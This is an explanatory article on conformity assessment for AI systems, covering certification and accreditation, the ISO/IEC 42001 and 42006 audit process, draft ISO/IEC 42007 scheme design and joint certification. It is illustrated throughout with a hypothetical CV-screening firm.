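# Conformity assessment for AI systems and its relation to ISO/IEC 42001 and other management-system standards

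## What conformity assessment is, and how certification and accreditation differ

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory measuring how hot a kettle's handle gets, an inspector checking a lift, an auditor examining a factory, and a manufacturer signing a declaration about its own goods. Buyers and regulators rely on the results because they can rarely check for themselves. The practice has recently extended to artificial intelligence. A company can now obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's AI Act will require an assessment of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market.

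The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) built the vocabulary of conformity assessment from terms first compiled for certifying manufactured goods. The current version, ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The demonstration can also show that they are not fulfilled. The *object* is whatever the requirements apply to: a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a claim, a person, an organisation, or several of these together. The object can be an AI system, the data behind it or the company that built it.

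A *specified requirement* is a "need or expectation that is stated", usually in a law or a standard. It may be as detailed as a temperature limit or as general as "safe to use". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft of a new edition of the guidelines on assessment schemes (ISO/IEC 17067), recommends wording requirements as results, with limits and tolerances where these apply, so that different assessors can apply them consistently. This is difficult for AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), an early working draft of guidance on schemes for AI systems, lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, explainability and truthfulness, but the table for their assessment methods and reference standards is blank. The drafters expect to drop any property that can't be turned into a stated requirement, since there would be nothing to assess it against.

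A *scheme* is the set of rules that specifies an assessment's object, requirements and method. According to the 2025 draft, every assessment follows one, even if the rules are only spoken and used once. The scheme owner, who develops and maintains the rules, can be a government, a trade association or the assessment body itself. Loose rules suit many different objects, but two bodies applying them may do such different work that their certificates are hard to compare. Detailed rules give consistent results, but they fit few objects and slow down improvements to the scheme.

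### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessors by their interest in the object being assessed. A *first party* provides the object or is the object. A developer testing its own model is a first party, and so is an outside consultant working on the developer's behalf and under its control. A *second party* has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include purchasers auditing suppliers, consumer organisations, and regulators that enforce product law. A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. Independence means freedom from someone else's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so a certifier whose fees come from the companies it certifies can still be a third party.

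A statement that an object conforms is called a *declaration* when the first party makes it and a *certification* when a third party makes it. A second party's statement has no specific name.

Third-party assessment is not always the better choice. ILNAS's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview by Luxembourg's standards and accreditation institute, says that first-party assessment may be enough for a simple, low-risk product. It may also be enough for a new and complex product if the manufacturer has more skill and better equipment than any outside body, and if an accredited in-house department, separate from design, production and sales, does the work. The second case sounds much like advanced AI, though the requirement for such a department is demanding. ILNAS still generally prefers a third party, arguing that the market trusts it more.

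### The steps every assessment shares

Suppose a body has to assess a program that ranks job applications. In the first stage, *selection*, it chooses which version of the program to examine, which sample of applications to feed it, and which standard to hold it to. In the next stage, *determination*, it gathers the facts. Determination can take several forms, whose names people outside the field tend to use interchangeably.

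Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how often a program ranks equally qualified men and women differently. Inspection examines the object and judges whether it conforms, with room for professional judgement where the requirements are general. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives a blood test as an everyday example of testing and the regular check of a fire extinguisher as one of inspection. An audit gathers information and evaluates how far the object fulfils the requirements, and is the usual way to examine how an organisation runs itself. Validation and verification often deal with claims. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past results is true. AI developers also use these two words for a stage in building a system, and the AI scheme guidance raises the reasonable concern that readers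 will confuse the two senses.

A test result holds only for the items tested, but a statement of conformity can cover the whole object, including everything outside the sample. That wider claim needs justification, so the body conducts a *review*, considering whether its selection and fact-finding were suitable, adequate and effective. It then makes a *decision* on whether the object has been shown to meet the requirements. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft treats the decision as "the defining activity of conformity assessment", though it lets one person review and decide at the same time. Some schemes stop earlier and deliver measurements without a decision.

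If the decision is favourable, the body issues a statement saying so, a step called *attestation*. The statement can be a certificate, a mark, a label or a database entry. The statement conveys assurance, but ISO/IEC 17000 states that it does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

Objects can change after they are certified, so a scheme can give the statement of conformity an expiry date or require *surveillance*, in which the body repeats some or all of its work to decide whether the statement is still valid. If the object no longer conforms, the body can suspend or withdraw the statement. Under the 2025 draft, scheme owners should weigh how likely failures are and how much harm they would do. Surveillance should be strong enough to counteract any incentive to let standards slip, but cheap enough that people still use the scheme. It can run at intervals or continuously, for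 example through automated monitoring. If a maker patches its software every few weeks, it is hard to decide how large a change can be before the old assessment lapses. In a draft of the ISO/IEC guidance for AI systems, the section on this problem contains the note "Not sure how to tackle this".

### The chain of trust

Someone who relies on a certificate for an AI system has to trust the body that assessed the system instead of the company that made it, and may know even less about that body. Accreditation addresses this problem. ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as a third-party attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities.

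Certification and accreditation are the same kind of act applied to different things. A certifier certifies a product, a person or an organisation's management system, and an accreditation body accredits the certifier. A software firm that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO 9001" should say "certified". "Certified by ISO" is also wrong, because ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Accreditation doesn't endorse any particular product, because the accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to test and may never have seen the products it tests.

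CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by two European standards organisations, describes five levels in the chain from the object being assessed to the accreditation body. The first and lowest level is the object, such as an AI system, and the requirements that apply to it. The second is the rules for assessment in a particular field, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. The third is the general standards that an assessment body must meet whatever its field. The fourth is the assessment activities for which the body seeks accreditation. The fifth is the requirements for accreditation bodies themselves.

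In the EU, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which works on a non-profit basis and does not compete with the bodies it accredits. Other accreditation bodies evaluate it and, if it passes, recognise its accreditations as equal to their own. Worldwide, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run such arrangements for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026, as IAF announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

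The chain therefore ends with accreditation bodies that evaluate one another, with no higher assessor. They have a reason to be strict, because one careless body devalues everyone's accreditations, but they may also have a reason to be lenient with peers who will later evaluate them.

Each activity has its own standard for the body that performs it:

| Activity | What the body does | Standard for the body |
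|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determines characteristics by a set procedure | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examines an object and judges whether it conforms | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system certification | Audits how an organisation runs itself and issues a certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certification | Evaluates a product, process or service and issues a certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 |
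| Validation and verification | Confirms that a claim is plausible (validation) or true (verification) | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Accreditation | Attests that an assessment body is competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The inspection standard has a new 2026 edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), a notice from the American accreditation body ANAB.

A body can meet one of these standards without being accredited to it. Under the draft guidance for AI schemes, a testing laboratory can show that it meets ISO/IEC 17025 through accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, or its own declaration. A laboratory's claim that it "conforms to ISO/IEC 17025" may therefore rest only on its own declaration. ISO advises buyers to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that accreditation is not compulsory and that a body without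 it is not necessarily disreputable.

### A certified factory and a tested kettle

The table separates management-system certification from product certification. For example, a kettle factory might be certified to ISO 9001, the quality-management standard. *ISO 9001:2026*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reports that more than a million organisations in 189 countries use the standard. To grant the certificate, auditors would look at how the factory sets quality goals, controls its processes, and finds and corrects its mistakes, but they would not need to test the kettles.

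When a laboratory tests a kettle model from the production line, technicians measure the temperature of the handle, check the insulation and see whether the switch cuts out when the kettle boils dry. They compare the results with the limits in a product standard. They do not assess whether the factory has a complaints procedure.

The two kinds of evidence are related, since a well-run factory is more likely to make its ten-thousandth kettle like its first. But neither replaces the other, because a certified factory can consistently make a badly designed kettle, and a chaotic workshop can make one that passes every test. ISO/IEC 42001 is comparable to the factory standard, as it covers how an organisation manages AI. Some contributors to the draft guidance for AI schemes objected to relying on management-system standards, because the organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk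 assessment, and both may fall short of what outsiders would accept. Others replied that many product certification schemes have long included a routine check of the management system.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

ISO standards are voluntary unless something else, such as a law or contract, requires compliance. EU law defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

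A law or regulation can cite a standard directly, and those the law covers must then meet it. Government programmes do much the same for assessment bodies. ANAB notes that outside assessors must meet ISO/IEC 17020 under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the US Defense Department uses to check its suppliers' computer security. Citation ties the law to something lawmakers do not control. When the two old accreditation organisations closed, regulators' documents still referred to their arrangements. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) asked regulators to substitute a model clause as soon as practicable, and to apply transition arrangements where they could not amend a text at once.

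Similarly, if a buyer's contract requires a supplier to hold a particular certificate, a supplier that loses it may be in breach, even though no statute mentions the certificate.

The EU's own mechanism is the *presumption of conformity*. Since 1985 the EU has tried to keep technical detail out of its product laws. The law states essential requirements in broad terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission has cited such a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that whoever follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that its product meets the law. The presumption can be rebutted and applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so ILNAS goes too far in writing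 that an organisation compliant with harmonised standards "is compliant with the legislation". CEN-CENELEC more carefully writes only that such organisations are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement.

A harmonised standard specifies the requirements an object must meet. EU product law separately determines who must check it, by choosing from a common set of procedures. These range from assessment by the manufacturer alone to verification of every item by a notified body, an assessment body that a member state has designated for the purpose.

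### Three questions to ask of any certificate

A certificate applies only to what was assessed. "ISO 9001 certified company" on a kettle box describes the company, and perhaps only one of its sites, not the kettle. The draft ISO/IEC guidance suggests that a certificate for an AI system should identify the system uniquely and state its intended users, its intended uses and any uses for which it is not intended. Without those details, a buyer cannot tell whether the certified system is the one on offer.

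The certificate should name the requirements that the subject was assessed against and their date of publication, because a new edition can differ a good deal from the old. It should also name the scheme, the set of rules for the assessment, because the same requirements can be examined more thoroughly under one scheme than another.

Identifying who assessed conformity means naming the issuing body, any other bodies that did the testing or auditing, and their accreditation status. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a laboratory's accreditation for electrical safety tests is not evidence that it can test a language model. For verification, ISO refers readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, or directly to the certifier and its accreditation body.

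## Choosing what to assess: the organisation, the AI system or both

Buyers can learn from a certificate only what the scheme owner set out to establish, so the choices made before an assessment starts matter a lot. An imaginary firm with 60 employees sells software for screening CVs. An employer uploads a job description and a few hundred applications, and the tool scores and ranks the applicants. It uses a language model licensed from a much larger company, and the firm releases a new version of the tool every few weeks. Employers have begun to ask for a certificate. The firm could have an auditor examine how it manages AI, have an assessment body examine the tool, or pay for both.

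### The planned guidance, ISO/IEC 42007

ISO and IEC are drafting guidance on conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, to be numbered ISO/IEC 42007. ANSI proposed the project in June 2024, six months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. Its *New Work Item Proposal* (ISO/IEC, 2024) argued that certification of organisations was well under way, but that scheme owners had no international guidance on certifying the AI systems themselves. ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) agreed that October to share the work with ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

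A committee draft of ISO/IEC 42007 went out for comment in November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007* (2025), a project page from the Serbian standards institute, ISS. The Draft International Standard followed in August 2026. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, DIN, gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. ISO's page lists the draft as in the enquiry phase and gives no result. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, whose staff include the project manager, expects publication in late 2027.

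The Draft International Standard has the same title and scope as the 2024 proposal. Little else about its content is public because the text has to be bought. DIN Media's sales page, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), lists it at 24 pages. The fullest public text is the working draft of 2 June 2024, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), which ANSI attached to its proposal. Several clauses in that draft are only drafters' notes, and the working group may since have rewritten or dropped any of it, but it is still a good guide to the decisions a scheme owner faces and the order in which they arise.

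### From the purpose to the certificate

The scheme owner first identifies who will rely on the certificate and for what. A legislator may want to cite the scheme in a regulation, and an employer may want to write it into a purchase contract. ISO/IEC (2025), the draft revision of the general guidelines on schemes (ISO/IEC 17067), advises owners to seek participation from interested parties and to record the scheme's purpose so that someone can later judge whether the scheme serves it. In CV screening, the employer pays for the tool and sees the certificate, but a wrong score mostly hurts applicants. If the owner consults only sellers and employers, the scheme could easily cover speed and availability but leave out fairness.

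The AI guidance also calls for owners to check whether an existing scheme would do. It warns against a proliferation of overlapping certificates that confuse users, cost money to maintain and add little. That cost would be a greater burden for a 60-person firm than for a large competitor.

Next the owner has to define the object of assessment. Under ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, the owner can name the eligible systems itself or let vendors describe theirs within set parameters. Either way, someone has to record the system's objectives, intended use, inputs, outputs, components and life-cycle stages, along with any link to a management system. According to the draft, a system's objectives can differ from its intended purpose. For example, the objective of the CV tool might be to predict which applicants a recruiter would invite, while its purpose is to help employers find the best candidates. If past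 recruiters chose badly, the tool could predict their choices very well but do poorly at finding the best candidates.

Intended use includes who will operate the system, how competent they are, and the limits of that use. If the firm has designed and tested its tool only on English-language applications for office jobs, a certificate shouldn't cover applications in Polish or for nursing posts. The life-cycle stages are inception, design, testing, deployment, monitoring and retirement. A certificate that covers only design and development gives an employer no assurance about how the tool behaves six months after installation.

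It is harder to decide which components to include. If the scheme includes the licensed language model, the firm needs information that its supplier may not want to give, but if the scheme leaves the model out, the certificate doesn't cover the part that reads the CVs. The finished ISO/IEC 42007 may not settle such questions. According to *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for a further standard posted by the British standards body BSI, ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the object of assessment. The proposed standard would set minimum contents for such a description, including the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context. The proposers argue that AI systems need this more than ordinary IT does, because they can adapt, perform differently on different data and give probabilistic outputs. They report that descriptions now vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes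 results from different assessment bodies hard to compare.

Once the object is fixed, the owner chooses which properties to assess. Some early commentators on the 2024 draft objected that nobody could ever finish evaluating a system against all 25 listed properties. The drafters replied that owners could choose among them and would probably start with only a few. This keeps a scheme affordable, but the scheme could then certify the CV tool for accuracy and availability without anyone checking whether it treats men and women alike. The draft adds five properties of a system *in use*, such as effectiveness and user satisfaction. Assessors can judge these only by observing real recruiters using the tool.

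The owner then turns each chosen property into requirements. The drafters recommend using international standards where they exist and including every law that applies where the system will be used. They also recommend requirements on how the developer acquires and manages data.

The depth of an assessment depends on risk. The 2024 draft lets an owner set several levels of evaluation according to how much harm a failure could do. It cites the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a standard for evaluating IT security, as a reference. According to the draft, the choice of level can also depend on how much human agency is involved in using an output. By that reasoning, a CV tool that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications needs closer examination than one that sorts applications by job type.

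When setting the level, an owner can also consider whether the vendor runs a conforming management system. The drafters don't state whether this should make the evaluation lighter or stricter, but presumably a well-managed firm would get a lighter one. This is risky if the owner has no evidence that well-managed firms make better systems of the kind in question. It would be safer to let the management system reduce how often checks are repeated, but not the depth of the first check.

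The owner also decides which activities the scheme needs, such as testing or auditing, who may carry them out, and whether earlier results count. This last decision matters a lot to a small firm, which will have already tested its own tool and won't want to pay someone to repeat the work. The 2024 draft lets the owner decide whether to accept the vendor's own results. Owners may also allow automated assessment, including the use of one AI system to evaluate another. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft treats the people or organisations that made the assessment tool, or are responsible for its use, as performing the assessment.

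The 2025 draft also describes how the owner can keep assessors careful by repeating or checking some of their work. The owner can keep the timing and method confidential so that assessors don't know which jobs will be checked. The draft acknowledges that this adds cost and suggests concentrating on the activities where attention to detail matters most.

Finally, the owner decides what the certificate will contain. An annex to the 2024 draft lists 15 possible elements, including the identity of the system, the scheme and the assessors, geographical or demographic limits on use, and the date by which the next assessment must be complete. Under other parts of the draft, the certificate is expected to name the life-cycle stages assessed and may refer to the jurisdictions and regulations considered. For the CV tool, a useful certificate might cover version 4.2 when used to help a recruiter with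 English-language applications for office jobs in Ireland, but not to reject applicants automatically. The annex doesn't make any of this compulsory. If an owner leaves these details out, a seller can easily present the certificate as covering more than the assessors examined.

### What happens after certification

The owner also decides what the assessment body does after issuing the certificate. ISO/IEC 17067 distinguishes types of product certification scheme mainly by their surveillance. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2013) and the 2025 draft of its successor contain the same numbered types, which in both are examples that owners can depart from. ISO lists the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase.

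In a type 1a scheme, the body examines one or more samples and certifies the product type, with no surveillance. The certificate doesn't cover items made later, though the maker may get permission to use it as a basis for declaring that they conform. A kettle factory's output may drift after certification. Copies of a program are identical, but the next release may differ, so a type 1a certificate for version 4.2 of the CV tool would leave an employer with only the firm's word for version 4.3. The AI guidance leaves open whether a certificate that stays valid until a system gets worse would belong to this type. Type 1b covers a single batch of products and is of little use for software that changes every few weeks.

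Types 2, 3 and 4 add repeated checks on samples, which come from the market under type 2, the factory under type 3, and either under type 4. Types 3 and 4 also include periodic assessment of the production process. For the CV tool, the closest equivalent to a market sample is the live service that an employer uses, and the closest to a factory sample is a version awaiting release. Checking the live service could reveal faults that arise from an employer's settings. However, an applicant who lost an interview because of a faulty ranking probably won't get it back, and ISO/IEC observe of goods in general that a maker may be able to do little about a fault once the product is out.

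A type 5 scheme can combine samples from the market or the factory with an assessment of the production process, an audit of the management system, or both. If surveillance includes management-system audits, the certification body must also audit the management system at the start. ISO/IEC's 2013 edition describes a model of this type as "often used and well-tried". Type 6 is for services and processes, and combines periodic management-system audits with periodic assessment of the service. It may suit the CV firm better if the firm hosts the tool and sells subscriptions. ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal lists types 5 and 6 among the foundations of the AI guidance.

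All these types are forms of product certification, for which the assessment body follows ISO/IEC 17065. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), the technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894, identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third parties that assess high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. This is probably because the procedure in the Act's February 2024 text, which the report analyses, involves work that an audit of the provider's organisation could not replace. A notified body examines the system's technical documentation, may look at the training and test data where necessary, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

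ISO/IEC's 2025 draft supports the preference. Its table of typical schemes lists auditing as the only common fact-finding method in management-system certification, while product certification can use audits, design reviews, inspections and tests. According to the same table, the provider may do the fact-finding in product certification as long as a third party reviews the results and makes the decision. An employer who reads "independently certified" on the CV tool should therefore ask who ran the tests.

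Product certification can still involve assessing the organisation. CEN-CENELEC liken the AI Act's notified-body procedure to an existing EU procedure in which the notified body assesses both the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design.

### Four views on "joint certification"

The 2024 draft uses the term *joint certification* for a scheme that includes both product and management-system certification and draws specifically on ISO/IEC 42001. Conformity assessment experts disagreed about the term, and the drafters recorded four views.

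Supporters of certifying both the system and the organisation say this gives the strongest grounds for trust. One body, working to ISO/IEC 17065, would certify the CV tool. Another, working to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, would certify the firm's AI management system. The best argument for doing both is that the firm may replace the tested version before an employer signs the contract, so the employer also needs to know whether the firm can catch faults in later versions.

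Other experts replied that many product certification schemes already check the management system, so a new name would only confuse the market. Schemes of types 5 and 6 do include such checks. The drafters were willing to give up the name, but answered that these schemes may simply accept the maker's management-system certificate. In joint certification, assessors would closely examine the management controls relevant to the product while evaluating it.

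A more basic objection is that a scheme should not rely on management systems at all, since organisations set their own objectives. Suppose the CV firm aims to match employers' past choices in 90% of cases. It could measure this diligently and meet the target every quarter while reproducing an old preference for male applicants. On this view, the scheme should concentrate on the AI system, because the requirements for the system come from outside the firm.

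The remaining critics thought the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too prominent a role. The EU has its own requirements in the AI Act, and the European Commission has asked for standards to support them. If worldwide guidance steers scheme owners towards ISO/IEC 42001, it may be less useful where the law requires something else. A European firm could pay for a certificate and still have much to do to comply with the Act. The drafters pointed out that many countries have no AI regulation, that they differ in economic and technical development, and that schemes based on the guidance would probably be voluntary at first.

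None of the four groups opposes assessing the AI system itself. They disagree over what evidence about the organisation adds to that assessment. Supporters of joint certification and those who found the name redundant both want this evidence, and differ mainly over how closely assessors should tie it to the product. The experts who rejected reliance on management systems doubt the value of this evidence because the firm is judged against a standard it sets itself. The critics of ISO/IEC 42001's prominence may accept the evidence but don't want global guidance to favour one source of it.

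The objection about self-chosen objectives is serious for a scheme that accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at face value, but weaker if the scheme owner sets the objectives. The 2024 draft suggests that owners could base requirements for an AI system on the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, a scheme could require the CV firm to run a named fairness test before each release and hold back any version that exceeds a stated limit, so the firm would no longer choose its own target. But such a scheme looks very much like type 5 product certification, which supports the view that no new name is needed.

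A scheme can also cover both objects without two full certifications. Under ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, each object has its own requirements and method of assessment. In one of the draft's examples, an independent body certifies docking services for pleasure boats, while the operator audits its own quality management system every year and declares the result. The CV firm could likewise have its tool certified and make a declaration about its management system. That would probably cost less than two certificates, and an employer would have independent evidence about the tool, which is harder for an outsider to judge than the management system.

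### What an employer would learn

The table compares the three kinds of certificate for an employer thinking of buying the CV tool. It assumes that the system-level scheme covers fairness and that the joint scheme combines the system-level scheme with certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

| Employer's question | Organisation-level certificate | System-level certificate | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
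| What did the assessors examine? | How the firm manages AI, within a stated scope | A named version of the tool, for stated uses | Both |
| Does the firm have people and procedures for dealing with AI risks? | Yes, within the certified scope | Only as far as the scheme includes management requirements | Yes, within the certified scope |
| Does the tool treat equally qualified men and women alike? | Not established | Yes, within the limits and conditions of the assessment | Yes, within the same limits and conditions |
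| Will the next version be as good? | Some indirect evidence, from the way the firm handles changes | Only if surveillance covers new versions | Better evidence, if assessors check new versions as well as the firm's handling of changes |
| Will the tool suit this employer's vacancies and applicants? | Not established | Only if they fall within the stated intended use | Only if they fall within the stated intended use |
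| Will this employer's recruiters use it properly? | Not established | Not established, unless the scheme covers the tool in use | Not established, unless the scheme covers the tool in use |

An employer who wants to know whether the tool is fair today learns nothing more from the joint certificate than from the system-level one. The joint certificate is more useful after the purchase, but only if the assessors connect their work on the system with their work on the organisation. If one body certifies version 4.2 and another separately confirms that the firm has a procedure for changes, nobody may have checked that the firm followed the procedure for version 4.3.

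The problem in the last row remains even under a well-designed joint scheme. In its presentation *AI Conformity Assessment* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute asks whether a management-system certificate and a product certificate together show that a service is trustworthy enough. The institute is studying joint certification, but warns against the fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must be sound because its parts are. Its working group is therefore examining how to assess a person and an AI system as a team, along with the service they provide and the organisation around them. In the CV example, a recruiter who reads only the first ten names on the list has in effect let the tool reject everyone else, even if its certificate describes it as an aid to human judgement.

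## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows and how the audit is done

If the CV-screening firm starts with the organisation-level certificate, a certifier will check it against ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and controls through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. A certificate shows that an independent body spent a week or two examining a sample of the firm's work and concluded that the firm met those requirements. The firm itself chooses much of what the auditors check it against, including the management system's boundaries, objectives and controls.

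### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, a structure that all modern ISO management-system standards share, as the compliance company Konfirmity points out. Under clause 4, the firm must identify who has a stake in its AI, decide the scope of its management system and determine its role. *What is an AIMS?*, an introduction from the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC, says the roles come from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard. Roughly, an AI producer designs and develops AI products, a provider supplies them to others, and a user uses them. One organisation can have several roles.

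The scope can be small, since the "organisation" in the standard can be a single department of a larger one, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI quality.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents, and clause 8 requires the firm to carry out its plans. Clause 9 requires the firm to monitor its results, audit itself and have management review the system, and clause 10 requires it to correct faults and improve. Someone who knows ISO 9001 will find much of this familiar. The parts specific to AI are mostly in clauses 6 and 8 and an annex of controls.

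The firm sets its AI objectives under clause 6. It might aim to answer applicants' complaints within ten days, or to keep the difference in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women below two percentage points. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the two-point limit or require the firm to have any objective about shortlisting rates.

The firm then carries out an *AI risk assessment*. It identifies what could prevent it from reaching its objectives, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. During *risk treatment*, the firm decides what to do about each risk and which controls it needs.

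In a separate *AI system impact assessment*, the firm has to consider what the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society. A risk assessment organised around the firm's objectives might rank the loss of a large customer first, whereas an impact assessment has to consider the applicant who never gets an interview. The firm must take the results into account in its risk assessment. This partly answers the objection that organisations set their own objectives, because the firm can't ignore applicants just because none of its objectives mentions them. But the firm still decides how serious the harm is and how much of it to accept.

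*ISO/IEC 42001 (AIMS) Beginner’s Guide* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts 38 controls in Annex A of the standard. They include recording where data came from, testing a system before release, keeping logs, giving outsiders a way to report harm, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The firm compares the controls it has chosen with this list to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can also add its own controls.

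The firm records the outcome in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. For example, the firm might exclude controls on training data because its supplier trained the language model. That would be reasonable if the firm used the model unchanged, but not if it had adjusted the scoring with employers' past hiring decisions. The statement is probably the most useful document in the management system for a buyer, because it shows what the firm has committed to doing.

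### Who may carry out the audit

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42001 had come out about a year and a half earlier, so the earliest certificates come from audits done before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42006 unchanged on 20 August 2026 as a national standard, the Japanese Standards Association (JSA)'s *JIS Q 42006：2026* (2026). CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), the draft European version, gives 10 October 2026 as the end of its public enquiry.

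A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits either, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may hire individual outside auditors, but may not outsource the audit to another organisation.

Each auditor needs a university degree or equivalent education and at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus at least one year of work related to AI systems. An auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and must recently have spent at least ten days auditing management systems or completed at least three such audits. Someone could meet these requirements without ever having built or tested a model.

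ISO/IEC 42006 requires more of the team as a whole. Between them, its members must know all the controls in Annex A, machine-learning techniques, and how to assess bias and data quality. They must also know how to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. The team can bring in a technical expert, who may advise but not act as an auditor. For the CV tool, a sensible certifier would find someone who understands both language models and discrimination in hiring.

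Experienced lead auditors were bound to be scarce at first. A lead auditor normally needs supervised experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits can count instead. An employer could reasonably ask which kind of audit the person who led the CV firm's audit had done.

### From application to decision

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, lists the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 side by side. Certification starts with an application in which the firm describes the scope it wants, its sites and staff, the work it outsources, and any consultant who helped build its management system. The certifier checks whether it has people competent to audit the firm's kind of AI,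 then accepts or declines the application.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the firm will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without that material, the audit can't begin until the firm arranges access.

*Stage 1* covers the design of the management system and the firm's readiness. Auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certifier, this visit usually lasts two days and includes a discussion with top management about the business and its strategy. The auditors point out anything that could count as a failure at stage 2, so the firm has time to fix it. If there is too much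 to fix, the certifier can postpone or cancel stage 2.

At *stage 2*, auditors check whether the firm does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. They can't examine everything, so they take samples. At the CV firm, they might choose version 4.2 and trace it from the first proposal to release. They could ask who approved it, whether anyone updated the impact assessment, what the fairness test found, and what the firm did if the result was over its limit. They might also trace how the firm handled a complaint from a rejected applicant.

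ISO/IEC 42006 does not require the auditors to run the tool themselves or repeat the firm's tests. But if the firm's fairness test used 50 invented CVs, all for recent graduates, a competent auditor may well ask why. NABCB's checklist states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", although auditors assess whether the management system enables the firm to meet its legal obligations.

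When auditors find that the firm doesn't meet a requirement, they record a *nonconformity*, identifying the requirement and the evidence. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, since that would be consultancy. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. For example, the CV firm would surely have a major nonconformity if it had never done an impact assessment, and would have a minor one if it had done five but forgotten to date one of them.

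The audit team recommends whether to certify the firm, but someone who took no part in the audit must decide. Before certifying the firm, the certifier must verify that it has corrected each major nonconformity and dealt with the cause. If the certifier can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the firm only needs an acceptable plan to fix it. A newly certified firm may therefore still have known minor faults, which the certificate won't mention.

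### The three years that follow

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits don't have to cover the whole system, but each must check the firm's internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, and how it advertises the certificate. Between audits, the firm must tell the certifier without delay about changes that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner or the departure of key technical staff.

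A yearly visit isn't much for a tool that changes every few weeks. For management systems that cover high-risk or sensitive AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier and the client to agree on extra surveillance linked to the client's own monitoring, which can include measurements that would justify another audit. The CV firm might agree to report any release in which the difference in shortlisting rates between men and women exceeded its limit, and the certifier would then decide whether to investigate. This is a good idea, but it relies on the firm to measure the right thing and report it honestly.

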